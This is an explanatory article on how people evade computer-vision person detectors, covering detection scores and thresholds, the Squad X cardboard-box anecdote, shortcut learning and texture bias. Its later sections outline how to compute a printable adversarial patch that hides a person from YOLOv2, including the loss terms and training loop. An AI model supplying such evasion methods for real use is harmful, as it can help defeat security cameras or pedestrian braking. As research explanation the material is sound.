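# How disguised and unusual-looking people escape computer-vision person detection

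## How a camera system finds people and how it misses them

Person detection is a task in computer vision, the field that gets computers to extract information from images. A person detector is a program that draws boxes around the people it finds in an image and gives each box a score. Surveillance systems use those boxes to trigger alarms, some cars use them to trigger braking, and some weapons can use them to pick out targets.

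A detector can miss a person who is present, or raise a false alarm by reporting a person who isn't there. People have deliberately caused misses by hiding under boxes, and researchers have done so by printing clothes with computer-generated patterns designed to defeat a particular detector. A detector also misses some people who aren't trying to hide, because they look unlike the people in the pictures engineers used to build the system.

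### From an image to a set of boxes

Engineers build a detector from a large collection of photographs in which human annotators have drawn and labelled a box around each object of interest. The engineers then run the photographs through a neural network (a program with millions of adjustable numbers) and adjust the numbers to bring the network's boxes closer to the annotators'. The usual collection is COCO (Common Objects in Context), which covers 80 kinds of everyday object, including people. The finished detector classes as a person whatever resembles the things annotators marked as people. In COCO that includes a lone hand, as Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé noted in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They used Inria instead, a collection whose pictures mostly show pedestrians from head to foot.

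Thys and colleagues studied YOLOv2, a detector that passes an image through a stack of layers. Layers near the input respond to simple features such as edges, and layers near the output respond to more abstract ones. The final output is a grid 32 times coarser than the image, so an image 416 pixels square gives a grid of 13 by 13, or 169 cells. Each cell holds five candidate boxes of different proportions, so the network always produces 845 candidates for an image of this size, even if it shows an empty field. Each candidate has four numbers for the position and size of the box, an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a class score for every kind of object in the training set. Multiplying the objectness score by the class score for "person" gives the confidence score, a number from 0 to 1.

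Nearly all candidate boxes score close to zero, and the program discards every box below a threshold, which the installer can change. Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same person, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it beyond a set limit, and repeats this with the next-best box until no duplicates remain. The rest of the system receives only the remaining boxes, so if a person's best box scores just below the threshold, the output is the same as if that person were not there.

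Distance makes all of this harder. Ultralytics, the company that publishes the current YOLO detectors, has its software scale each picture to fit within 640 pixels unless the user chooses otherwise. A frame 3,840 pixels wide then shrinks sixfold, and a pedestrian who stood 120 pixels tall in it ends up 20 pixels tall. Small objects can also go short in training. As Jocher, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), recent YOLO versions train on an object only through grid points that fall inside its box. A very small box may contain none, and then the object contributes nothing. (YOLO26 enlarges such boxes for that one step.)

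All YOLO ("you only look once") detectors predict their boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, from 2015, is slower because it takes two steps: one part of the network proposes regions that may hold an object, and another part classifies the regions and tightens the boxes. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, start from a fixed number of "object queries". Their training pairs each real object with exactly one query, which removes the need for NMS. Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026 and has announced YOLO27 without a launch date. YOLO26 can also run without NMS, though the company's software applies it unless the user switches it off. The largest YOLO26 reaches an average precision (explained in the next pages) of 57.5% on COCO. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) claim in *RF-DETR* that their largest transformer detector exceeds 60%, to their knowledge a first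 for a real-time model. *GTR* (September 2026), a comparison of real-time detectors, reports 59.4% for its own largest model. Ultralytics still supports YOLOv3 for legacy projects, so a given camera may use a detector that is years older than the latest published ones.

### What the threshold decides

In an invented example, a camera covers a goods yard with the detection threshold set at 0.5. A worker walks across, the best box around her scores 0.62, and the system reports a person. The next evening she crosses in a jacket with a deceptive pattern. The best box now scores 0.41, about a third lower, so the system discards it and reports no one.

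The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold to 0.4. Suppose ten people cross the yard that evening. Nine wear ordinary clothes and score above 0.5, and the tenth is the worker in the jacket. The detector also puts "person" boxes on seven things that are not people. A coat on a hook scores 0.53, and the other six (a poster, a stack of tyres, some reflections) score between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Threshold | People found | People missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
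|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 59% |

Lowering the threshold finds one more person but adds six false alarms. The gain may not last, because the next jacket can push the wearer's score down to 0.35, below the new threshold. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) computed a camouflage pattern by lowering the score of whichever box best fitted the wearer, using a formula that contains no threshold.

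False alarms cause problems that a benchmark can hide. Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Score*, describe a robot that keeps entering its safety state because it detects too many obstacles, and an intrusion alarm that goes off so often that the guard ignores it. They ran a range of detectors at confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.95 and complained that published results often use thresholds under 0.25, sometimes under 0.05, which readers have to look up in the source code. Ultralytics sets 0.25 by default. It says that thresholds of 0.5 and above give fewer and more certain boxes, while 0.1 to 0.25 gives more boxes and some noise.

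A score of 0.62 also does not mean a 62% chance that a person is there, though Wenkel and colleagues warn that people without expert knowledge tend to read it that way. The same score can mean different things in different detectors. At a threshold of 0.8, the DETR models in their test still produced many boxes, while most other models produced few or none. When they picked the best threshold for each detector, using a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, most models found between 0.8 and 1.4 objects for every one they missed, or roughly 44% to 58% of the objects present. Even a well-chosen threshold can therefore leave many misses, but these figures cover every kind of object in COCO and detectors that are now at least five years old, so they can't be used to estimate how many people a current system misses.

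### Counting hits and misses

A detection counts as a hit when the predicted box matches the person's true box closely enough. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The most common cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.7, according to *3D Object Detection for Self-Driving Cars Using Video and LiDAR*. The predicted box is a hit at the 0.5 cut-off, but the person is counted as missed at 0.7.

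Recall is the share of the people present that the detector reports. In the goods yard, it was 90% at the higher threshold and 100% at the lower one. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and the last column of the table above gives it for each threshold.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all score thresholds. The calculation ranks all boxes by score and works out precision and recall at each step down the list. Suppose four people are present and the detector returns five boxes, which are, from highest score to lowest, a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Precision at each hit is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector missed the fourth person, who contributes zero, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. *Detection and classification of neurons and glial cells* applies the same method to cells in mouse brains.

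The false alarm at the bottom of that list did not change the AP, and ten more below it would not have either. This is why Wenkel and colleagues say that COCO's measure barely penalises low-scoring false alarms. COCO averages AP over ten IoU cut-offs, from 0.5 to 0.95, and over all its object categories. A box in the right place but slightly loose loses points at the strict cut-offs, and so does a badly placed box around a toaster. YOLO26's 57.5% therefore does not mean that it misses 42.5% of people.

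Studies of disguises mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the detector misses the disguised person under the study's own threshold and overlap rule. If the detector finds the disguised person in 50 of 200 test images, the ASR is 75% and the recall is 25%.

An ASR depends on the test conditions. The worker's jacket at 0.41 counts as a success in a study with a threshold of 0.5 and a failure in one with a threshold of 0.4. Image size matters because it determines how many pixels a person occupies. A person 60 pixels tall in a 416-pixel image would be about 92 pixels tall in a 640-pixel version. Distance and viewing angle also have a large effect. In computer-rendered tests, the ASR of the pattern designed by Wang and colleagues fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, and from 98.8% with the camera 5 degrees off the horizontal to 88.9% at 30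 degrees. The ASR of random camouflage, which was not computed to fool the detector, rose from 16.8% at 3 metres to 32.2% at 9, presumably because the detector is less reliable on small figures whatever they wear. A good part of the computed pattern's 60.8% at 9 metres may therefore be due to the figure's small size rather than the pattern.

The same method can also score very differently in different tests. Thys and colleagues designed a printed patch to fool YOLOv2 and, at a threshold of 0.4, cut recall to 26.46%, which would make an ASR of roughly 74%. They measured recall against YOLOv2's own detections in the undisguised pictures, so recall without a patch was 100% by construction. When Wang and colleagues tested this 2019 method on YOLOv5 with other images, its ASR was 12.6%, no better than the 12.8% for random camouflage. Repeating the patch all over the clothing raised it to 62.1%.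 The results could differ this much without either team having made a mistake. Wang and colleagues give their image size, distances and angles, but no confidence threshold in the main text of their paper, so even their figures are hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Three causes of a miss

The simplest cause of a missed detection is that something covers the person. In a test of the US military's Squad X programme, Marines hid under a cardboard box, which left very little human shape visible to the camera. Training a system on more pictures of people cannot reveal a body that isn't in the image, though the system might still flag a moving box as suspicious or use a different sensor.

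A detector can miss a person in full view because that person looks unlike the people in its training images. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, and they call the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution. Robinson and colleagues found that leading detectors, including YOLOv8, perform poorly on image datasets that differ markedly from COCO, and they blame designs and training schedules tuned to COCO. Their evidence concerns whole datasets, which differ from COCO in the kinds of objects and the number of objects per image. It supports the mechanism but does not measure how often detectors miss oddly dressed people.

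Small choices in training can affect what a detector will recognize as a person. Developers often flip training pictures upside down to add variety. Robinson and colleagues advise against this for a self-driving car, because the detector might then report people in puddle reflections. The advice is sensible, but it gives the detector less practice with people who really are upside down.

The remaining cause is the adversarial example, an input that someone has computed to make the model err, usually by using the model's own gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. Thys and colleagues kept the network fixed and repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a picture for printing until the detection scores around the person carrying it dropped. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target model and black-box if not. A pattern transfers if it also works on a model it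 was not computed for.

These causes can be hard to tell apart because any patterned garment also covers part of the body and may look unusual. Experimenters separate them with a control. Thys and colleagues put a patch of random noise on the same people in the same way as their computed patch. Recall with the noise patch was 87.14%, so merely having a strange square on the chest lowered recall by about 13 points, and the computed patch lowered it by a further 61.

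### Detecting, classifying and acting

YOLOv2 scores whether a box contains an object (objectness) separately from whether that object is a person (class), so an attack can target either score. When Thys and colleagues lowered only the class score, recall was still 77.58%, and the detector tended to keep its box and change the label. One patch, made by lowering the product of both scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering only the objectness score worked far better, reducing recall to 26.46%.

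The effect of a wrong label depends on what the system does next. Ultralytics' software lets an operator limit detection to certain kinds of object. An alarm set to detect only people will discard the "teddy bear" and its bounding box, and will not sound. A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when its sensors detect an obstacle or pedestrian ahead, could in principle stop for a large "teddy bear" in its lane if its designers programmed it to brake for objects it cannot identify.

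Most systems also act on video, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) is measured on single images. In consecutive frames, the same pattern faces the same camera at nearly the same angle, so misses come in runs. If frames were independent, a disguise that fooled the detector in 75% of them would escape detection in ten consecutive frames only about 6% of the time. Wenkel and colleagues single out runs of misses as likely to cause severe damage. A guard may see a missed intruder on the next camera, but a car has only a second or two to brake. For an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, the deadly error can be a false alarm in which the system mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

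## Marines under a cardboard box

The Marines hid under a cardboard box, which required no computed pattern or knowledge of the software. They were taking part in Squad X, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to develop robots and sensors that would warn infantry squads of approaching people. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme, later described the test to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who published the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

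A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system, which gave the engineers pictures to train it on. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and the system detected none of them. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

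### How good the evidence is

No known technical report describes the test. The evidence is one man's recollection, which Scharre wrote down and journalists repeated. The retellings differ in small ways. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives the somersaulters' distance as 300 yards. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) attributes an explanation to Root, but Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes the same explanation as Scharre's own writing.

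The gaps in these accounts matter more than the discrepancies between them. The accounts describe the methods of only five of the eight men, and they don't mention how well the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether somersaults fooled the robot or whether its program had crashed or its camera was badly aimed.

It is also unclear which sensors the robot used. Stone reported in *Knock, knock. Who's there?* that Squad X ground robots combined infrared scans, motion detection and still images, and sent the results to a soldier's map display. A motion detector should have registered a man rolling across a road. Either the robot in this test had no motion detector, or its software ignored movement it did not attribute to a person.

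A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, the research branch of the programme. The spokesperson said the system exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not show what AI could do in 2023.

None of these accounts dates the test. It probably took place between 2017, when Root joined DARPA (Federal Computer Week, 2019), and June 2019, when he moved to another of its offices (DARPA's *Philip Root*, his official biography). An earlier trial somewhere else seems more likely than the weeklong series at Twentynine Palms, California, that the agency announced in DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018). That series was the right length, but the announcement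 does not mention the game, and the terrain fits badly. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes the next trials at the same base as moving between natural desert and mock city blocks, where a fir tree would be hard to find.

All eight attempts succeeded, but eight is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Let *p* be the chance that a Marine using tricks like these gets through. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all eight succeed is *p*⁸, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69. If the true chance were below 69%, eight successes out of eight would happen less than one time in twenty, so 69% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on *p*.

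But the attempts were not independent. The two men under the box could only succeed or fail together, and the same is largely true of the two somersaulters. If we count each pair as one attempt, there are six attempts and the bound falls to 61%. If we count only the three tricks that anyone has described, it falls to 37%. The Marines also chose what to try, so *p* doesn't measure how often the prototype would have missed a person who wasn't trying to hide. The test is good evidence that people could beat the prototype, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how reliably they could do so.

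### What six days of walking can teach

Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift, since the engineers had trained the system on people walking. Root had recognized the difficulty, telling Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a walking human looks different from a standing one.

This explains the somersaults better than the box, which left little of the men to detect. A somersaulting man is in full view, and only his posture and movement are new. The fir tree disguise both hid the man and changed how he looked.

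A system with such a weakness can look finished to the people who built it because of how engineers usually test. They split their pictures at random, train on one part and test on the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that this kind of test cannot show whether a network has learned what its designers intended or a shortcut, which they define as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions.

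They demonstrate this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers move the shapes to other positions, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned where the shapes are and not what they look like. Position and shape both predicted the correct answer in training, so the network had no way to learn which one mattered. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

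The same reasoning applies to the Marines. If the engineers had set aside a tenth of the six days' pictures for testing, all four rules in this invented example would have gotten a perfect score, because everyone in those pictures is walking too.

| Rule the network might have learned | Walking Marine | Somersaulting Marine | Marine behind a fir tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outline taller than it is wide | Found | Missed while curled up | Found |
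| A pair of swinging legs | Found | Missed | Missed if the branches reach low enough |
| Uniform cloth and skin | Found | Found | Missed if the branches are dense |
| A human body in any posture | Found | Found | Depends on how much shows |

No one has published what the Squad X system had learned. If the system was otherwise working that day, the somersaults suggest that it relied on something about walking.

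Geirhos and colleagues cite a shortcut in a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Image classifiers that usually recognize cows can fail when the cow is on a beach, because most cows in the training pictures stood on grass. Animals use shortcuts too. Rats in one laboratory seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, because they were smelling the paint.

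The star-and-moon network is a toy example, and the researchers note that a convolutional network, then the standard type for images, could not have taken that shortcut. Its design largely prevents it from using position. The choice of network therefore matters as well as the choice of pictures, though ruling out one shortcut leaves others.

### Texture and shape

Convolutional networks did take one shortcut, relying on surface texture. To measure this, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture did not match, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each picture to volunteers for 0.3 seconds and gave the same pictures to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The volunteers and the networks chose from the same 16 categories.

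Most of the networks classified the cat as an elephant. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

Texture alone was enough for a good test score. The researchers tried a network that was limited to patches 9 pixels square, far too small to show an animal's outline. The correct label was among its top five guesses, out of 1,000 categories, for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the shapes mostly intact but made the textures useless as clues. When a network of the same type was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, its top five guesses included the correct label for only 10% of them.

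Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's share of shape-based answers from 22% to 81%. Training the network on both repainted and ordinary pictures raised the average precision of a Faster R-CNN built on it, which detects people and objects, from 70.7% to 75.1% on a standard test. Repainted pictures alone gave 70.6%, so the gain came from the mixture.

These results are dated, since the networks are from 2012 to 2015, and "person" was not among the 16 categories. Texture also doesn't explain all of the Marines' tricks. A network that relied on texture might well mistake a man behind fir branches for a tree, but it should recognize a somersaulting Marine more easily than a network that relied on outline, because his uniform looks the same either way up. The title of *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) suggests that work on the problem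 continues.

### Camouflage tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems learn from text as well as pictures. An open-vocabulary detector takes a written prompt and draws boxes around whatever matches it, including kinds of object that no one labelled in its training pictures. A vision-language model answers questions about an image. Both are trained on far more varied material than six days of Marines walking, but they still have trouble with camouflage.

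*SDDF* (2026) introduces a set of pictures of camouflaged objects, with detailed written descriptions, for testing open-vocabulary detectors. The task is hard mainly because the objects look so much like their surroundings, but also because the AI models that write the descriptions add confusing or merely decorative words. A method designed for the task reached an average precision of 56.4. This can't be meaningfully compared with YOLO26's similar score on COCO, because the two tests use different pictures and categories.

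Another approach outlines an object and then uses a vision-language model to identify it. *Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a weakness in each step. General-purpose outlining models work best on objects with clear edges and tend to miss faint ones. The vision-language model was trained on whole images but has to identify a small cut-out piece. The paper proposes guiding the outlining with information the vision-language model has extracted from the image.

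*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on pictures based on Ishihara plates, the dotted discs that opticians use to check for colour blindness. The models struggled to separate the hidden figure from the background. Training that matched each camouflaged picture with its plain silhouette helped them recover the overall shape. This loosely resembles the earlier finding that networks can learn to use shape if their training requires it.

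These three works concern camouflaged objects in general. They don't test people under boxes or rolling along the ground, so they can't show how a current system would have done in the traffic circle. A Squad X experiment is a closer comparison for camouflaged people. Root described it in AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, an interview from the programme's final year. AI on drones tried to identify Marines in different camouflage uniforms and surroundings, and some of the Marines blended into the background. Root gave no detection rates.

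### The simplest trick that works

In 2018, most research on fooling image classifiers assumed that the attacker was given a randomly chosen picture and could change it only slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, which is quite unlike hiding under a cardboard box. Given a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looked for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, that made the model's error on *x* + δ as large as possible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers on defences that used these rules or something close to them. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow the rules and found none.

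The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Researchers had worried that someone could make a self-driving car miss one by altering it very slightly, but that takes skill and effort and may not work on a particular car's software. Knocking the sign over takes neither, and it works in any light and from any angle. Likewise, someone who wants to defeat a traffic camera can put mud on the number plate. Gilmer and colleagues also collected pictures with which ordinary users had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

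To support the argument, the researchers tested the strongest known defence for a set of handwritten digits, which protected against small changes to every pixel. When they scribbled over the background and left the digits legible, the defence failed every time. Even drawing a line across the picture at a random angle usually worked within a handful of attempts, with a median of six. The experiment didn't involve detecting people, but it shows that a defence against one kind of trick may offer no protection against a cruder one.

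Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The cardboard box fits that definition, although many researchers reserve the term for slightly altered pictures. The disguises an attacker can use depend largely on whether people are watching too. In the paper's example of a face-recognition system at an entrance, intruders need a disguise that looks like a real face if guards are on patrol, but can wear anything if there are none. The Marines had no sentry to get past, so their giggling didn't give them away.

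One objection came from a co-author, Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the research on small changes. He agreed that tests should resemble real conditions more closely, but argued that the number of mistakes a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. The box trick was easy to find, but it is unknown whether it would have worked a second time or on another company's detector.

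### Whether more data would solve it

An obvious response to the Squad X story is that the engineers should have collected more varied pictures. If six days of walking produced a system that recognized only walkers, six days of crawling, rolling and crouching should produce a better one. The experiment with repainted pictures supports this, since different training data made the same network rely on shape instead of texture. Root also favoured more data. He told AFCEA that his team had collected nearly a terabyte in its final experiment, and suggested that the military own such data and use it to keep training each unit's AI.

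This probably works for unusual postures. Human joints bend in a limited number of ways, so a detector trained on many postures has a fair chance of recognizing a new one. It should work best for people who aren't trying to hide, such as someone who has fallen in the road, because they don't change their behaviour when the detector improves.

The box is harder to deal with because an occupied box can look exactly like an empty one from the outside. Engineers could add pictures of boxes with Marines inside to the training data and label them "person", but the detector might then report empty boxes too. On a street with twenty empty boxes and one occupied one, a detector that reported every box would raise twenty false alarms to find one man. Movement would help tell them apart, but only while the man inside was moving.

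The reply is weakest against people who keep inventing new tricks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the outcome depends heavily on who moves first. If attackers settle on a method that does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. In the Squad X test, the defenders moved first. They prepared for six days, and the Marines beat them within a day. If the engineers had then added somersaults, boxes and fir trees to the training data, the Marines could have tried something else, such as a bedsheet or a wheelbarrow. Scharre told Task & Purpose that there will always be such edge cases because people can always adapt. A larger collection of pictures does not remove the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

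Defenders can live with a contest like this if they learn of their failures quickly. Spammers keep changing their wording, but readers can report the messages that get through and operators can retrain the filter, so it remains useful without ever being perfect. When a detector misses a person, there is no alarm and no picture for anyone to check. Root's team learned of its eight misses because the Marines were playing a game and wanted to be seen winning, whereas an infantry squad might not learn of a miss until the intruder opened fire.

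This also limits what DARPA's report of a better second experiment can show. If the people approaching the robot that time were following a script, the result shows only how well the system handled tricks its engineers already knew about. Testing it against unfamiliar tricks would have required people who were free to try something new.

Retraining does make it harder for an intruder to escape detection, because the easy tricks stop working first. Those tricks also have drawbacks. Somersaulting for 300 metres is exhausting, and a man under a box can't see much, run, or pass other people without attracting attention. Someone who wants to walk normally down a street and still escape the detector needs a disguise that lets them move freely and doesn't alarm passers-by. For that person, computing and printing a pattern might be worth the effort.

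## The printed patch of 2019

Thys and colleagues, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, computed a pattern that hides people from the detector YOLOv2 and printed it as a square about 40 centimetres on a side. When someone faces the camera and holds the square in front of their body, the detector often draws no box around them, even though they are in full view. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tried this on people before.

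### From stop signs to people

The method builds on a sticker that Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) described in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a table with a banana on it, and a standard image classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid the printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Most earlier attacks altered one particular picture. The sticker had to work in almost any picture, so Brown and colleagues searched for the patch *p* that maximizes

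E[ log Pr("toaster" | A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ].

Here *x* is a random photograph, *l* a random place in it, and *t* a random rotation and change of size. A applies *t* to the patch and pastes it into *x* at *l*, and E is the average over these random choices. A patch that works only on a wooden table, or only when it lies perfectly straight, scores poorly on average, so the search moves away from it. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

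A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so the sticker only has to be more prominent than everything else in view. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector, which lists every object it finds, would report the sticker as a toaster and still find the other objects. Hiding something from a detector therefore requires a pattern that suppresses its detection, and other teams had done this with stop signs before 2019.

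Stop signs are easier targets than people because they are all octagons, nearly all red, and mostly stand at the side of a street. An attacker can photograph one sign, work out exactly where a sticker will sit on it, and calculate the other views. People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, appear against any background, and look different from behind. The patch also has no fixed spot on a person. Thys and colleagues dealt with this variety by computing their patch on photographs of many real people instead of distorted copies of one image.

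### The optimization loop

The patch starts as a square of random pixels. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It runs YOLOv2 on the photographs and notes where the detector finds people.
2. It pastes the current patch onto each person, always at the same position relative to the person's box.
3. It varies each pasted copy at random, rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way, making it larger or smaller, changing its brightness and contrast, and adding noise.
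4. It feeds the altered photographs back to YOLOv2 in a batch and reads the highest score that remains.
5. It works out how each pixel of the patch affected that score and changes the pixels slightly to lower it.

The last step uses the same mathematics as ordinary training, but the program adjusts the patch instead of the network's weights. This works only if the program can trace backwards through every operation between the patch and the score, including the random rotation and the change in brightness.

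The random changes imitate the tilting, changing light and lens blur that affect a printed patch in front of a camera. Suppose that making one pixel redder lowers the score by 0.03 when the patch hangs straight but raises it by 0.02 at each of two tilted angles. The change slightly raises the average score over the three angles, which makes the patch worse, so the program rejects it.

The detector supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore make a patch using footage from the place they want to enter. The researchers presume that such a patch would work better than a general one, but did not test this.

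### What the program minimizes

A pattern that lowers the score on a screen may be impossible to print or may turn to mush on camera. The program therefore minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj.

L_nps is the non-printability score. For each pixel in the patch, the program measures the difference from the closest colour a printer can produce, then adds up the differences. In a simplified greyscale example, where brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the printer can produce only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.95 adds 0.05 and a pixel of 0.7 adds 0.2.

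L_tv, the total variation, penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, it adds

√[(p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)²].

A pixel of 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.9 adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, while a pixel that matches both neighbours adds nothing. This favours smooth areas of colour over fine specks, which a camera a few metres away would blend together.

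L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, and it is the only term that serves to hide people. Using the highest score makes sense because a single remaining box is enough to detect a person. The researchers also tried replacing the objectness score with the class score for "person", or with the product of the two. They set the weights α and β by experiment.

### Results

The researchers tested the patches on a separate set of Inria photographs, with the detection threshold at 0.4. The last column below shows the share of detections remaining with the noise patch that each computed patch eliminates.

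| Pattern on the person | Recall | Detections removed, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| Random noise | 87.14% | |
| Computed to lower the class score | 77.58% | 11% |
| Computed to lower class score × objectness | 39.31% | 55% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% | 70% |

The top row is 100% by construction, because the count excludes people whom YOLOv2 missed in ordinary clothes. The table measures how many of a system's alarms a patch would cancel, which is relevant to an intruder, but it doesn't show what share of all the people present YOLOv2 would find.

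With the class-score patch, the detector missed 22% of people. Comparison with the noise patch, which served as a control, shows that more than half of that effect comes from having any square on the chest.

All these figures come from patches that a program pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it seems "to work quite well". They didn't say how many frames, distances or people they tested, and they didn't mention a printed noise patch for comparison. The film shows that a printed patch can work, but the 26.46% doesn't measure how often it does. In a 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues found the patch weak against a newer detector.

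### Position and other detectors

When the patch failed in the test photographs, it was usually off-centre on the person. The program had trained the patch in only one position, so someone carrying the printed version has to hold it there. Later work suggests that this sensitivity to position came partly from the training. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) found in *Suppress with a Patch* that placing a patch at random positions during training made it much stronger than keeping it in one spot. However, their experiments varied the patch's position in the image rather than on a person's body.

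The patches also did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different design, such as the two-step Faster R-CNN. A patch that resembles a teddy bear loses some of its effect against a detector that was not trained to recognize teddy bears. Thys and colleagues suggested computing a patch on several detectors at once, as Brown and colleagues had done with five classifiers.

Transfer has since become easier, at least on benchmarks. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested 280 patches on 28 detectors. Patches computed on larger models transferred better than those computed on smaller ones, and the newest detectors, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, were the most resistant. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions.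 Those patches were generally more effective on Inria than on COCO, which the paper attributes to Inria's simpler backgrounds. If that is right, the Inria photographs probably also made the 2019 patch look more effective than it would against busier backgrounds.

### Many small changes that add up

It is surprising that a printed pattern can hide a person from YOLOv2, which detects people in all kinds of clothes. Most research into the cause has studied image classifiers and noise too faint for people to notice.

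*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation. A simple person detector could multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight, add up the results to get a score *s*, and turn the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). In this example, the picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is +0.02 or −0.02. One photograph of a person scores 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

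An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. No one would notice the difference. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. The probability falls to 0.27, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the person.

If the attacker had instead chosen the direction of each pixel's change at random, the effects on the score would mostly have cancelled out. The score would typically have moved by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, leaving the probability at about 0.73. This is why a detector can work despite random noise from a grainy camera yet fail on a computed pattern of the same strength.

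Shifting *n* pixels by ε each moves the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights, so the more pixels there are, the less each one has to change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this also works on real networks, which are not linear as a whole but behave almost linearly because engineers choose components that are easy to train, and these tend to be close to linear. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. With ε at 0.1, it made a network misclassify 87.15% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

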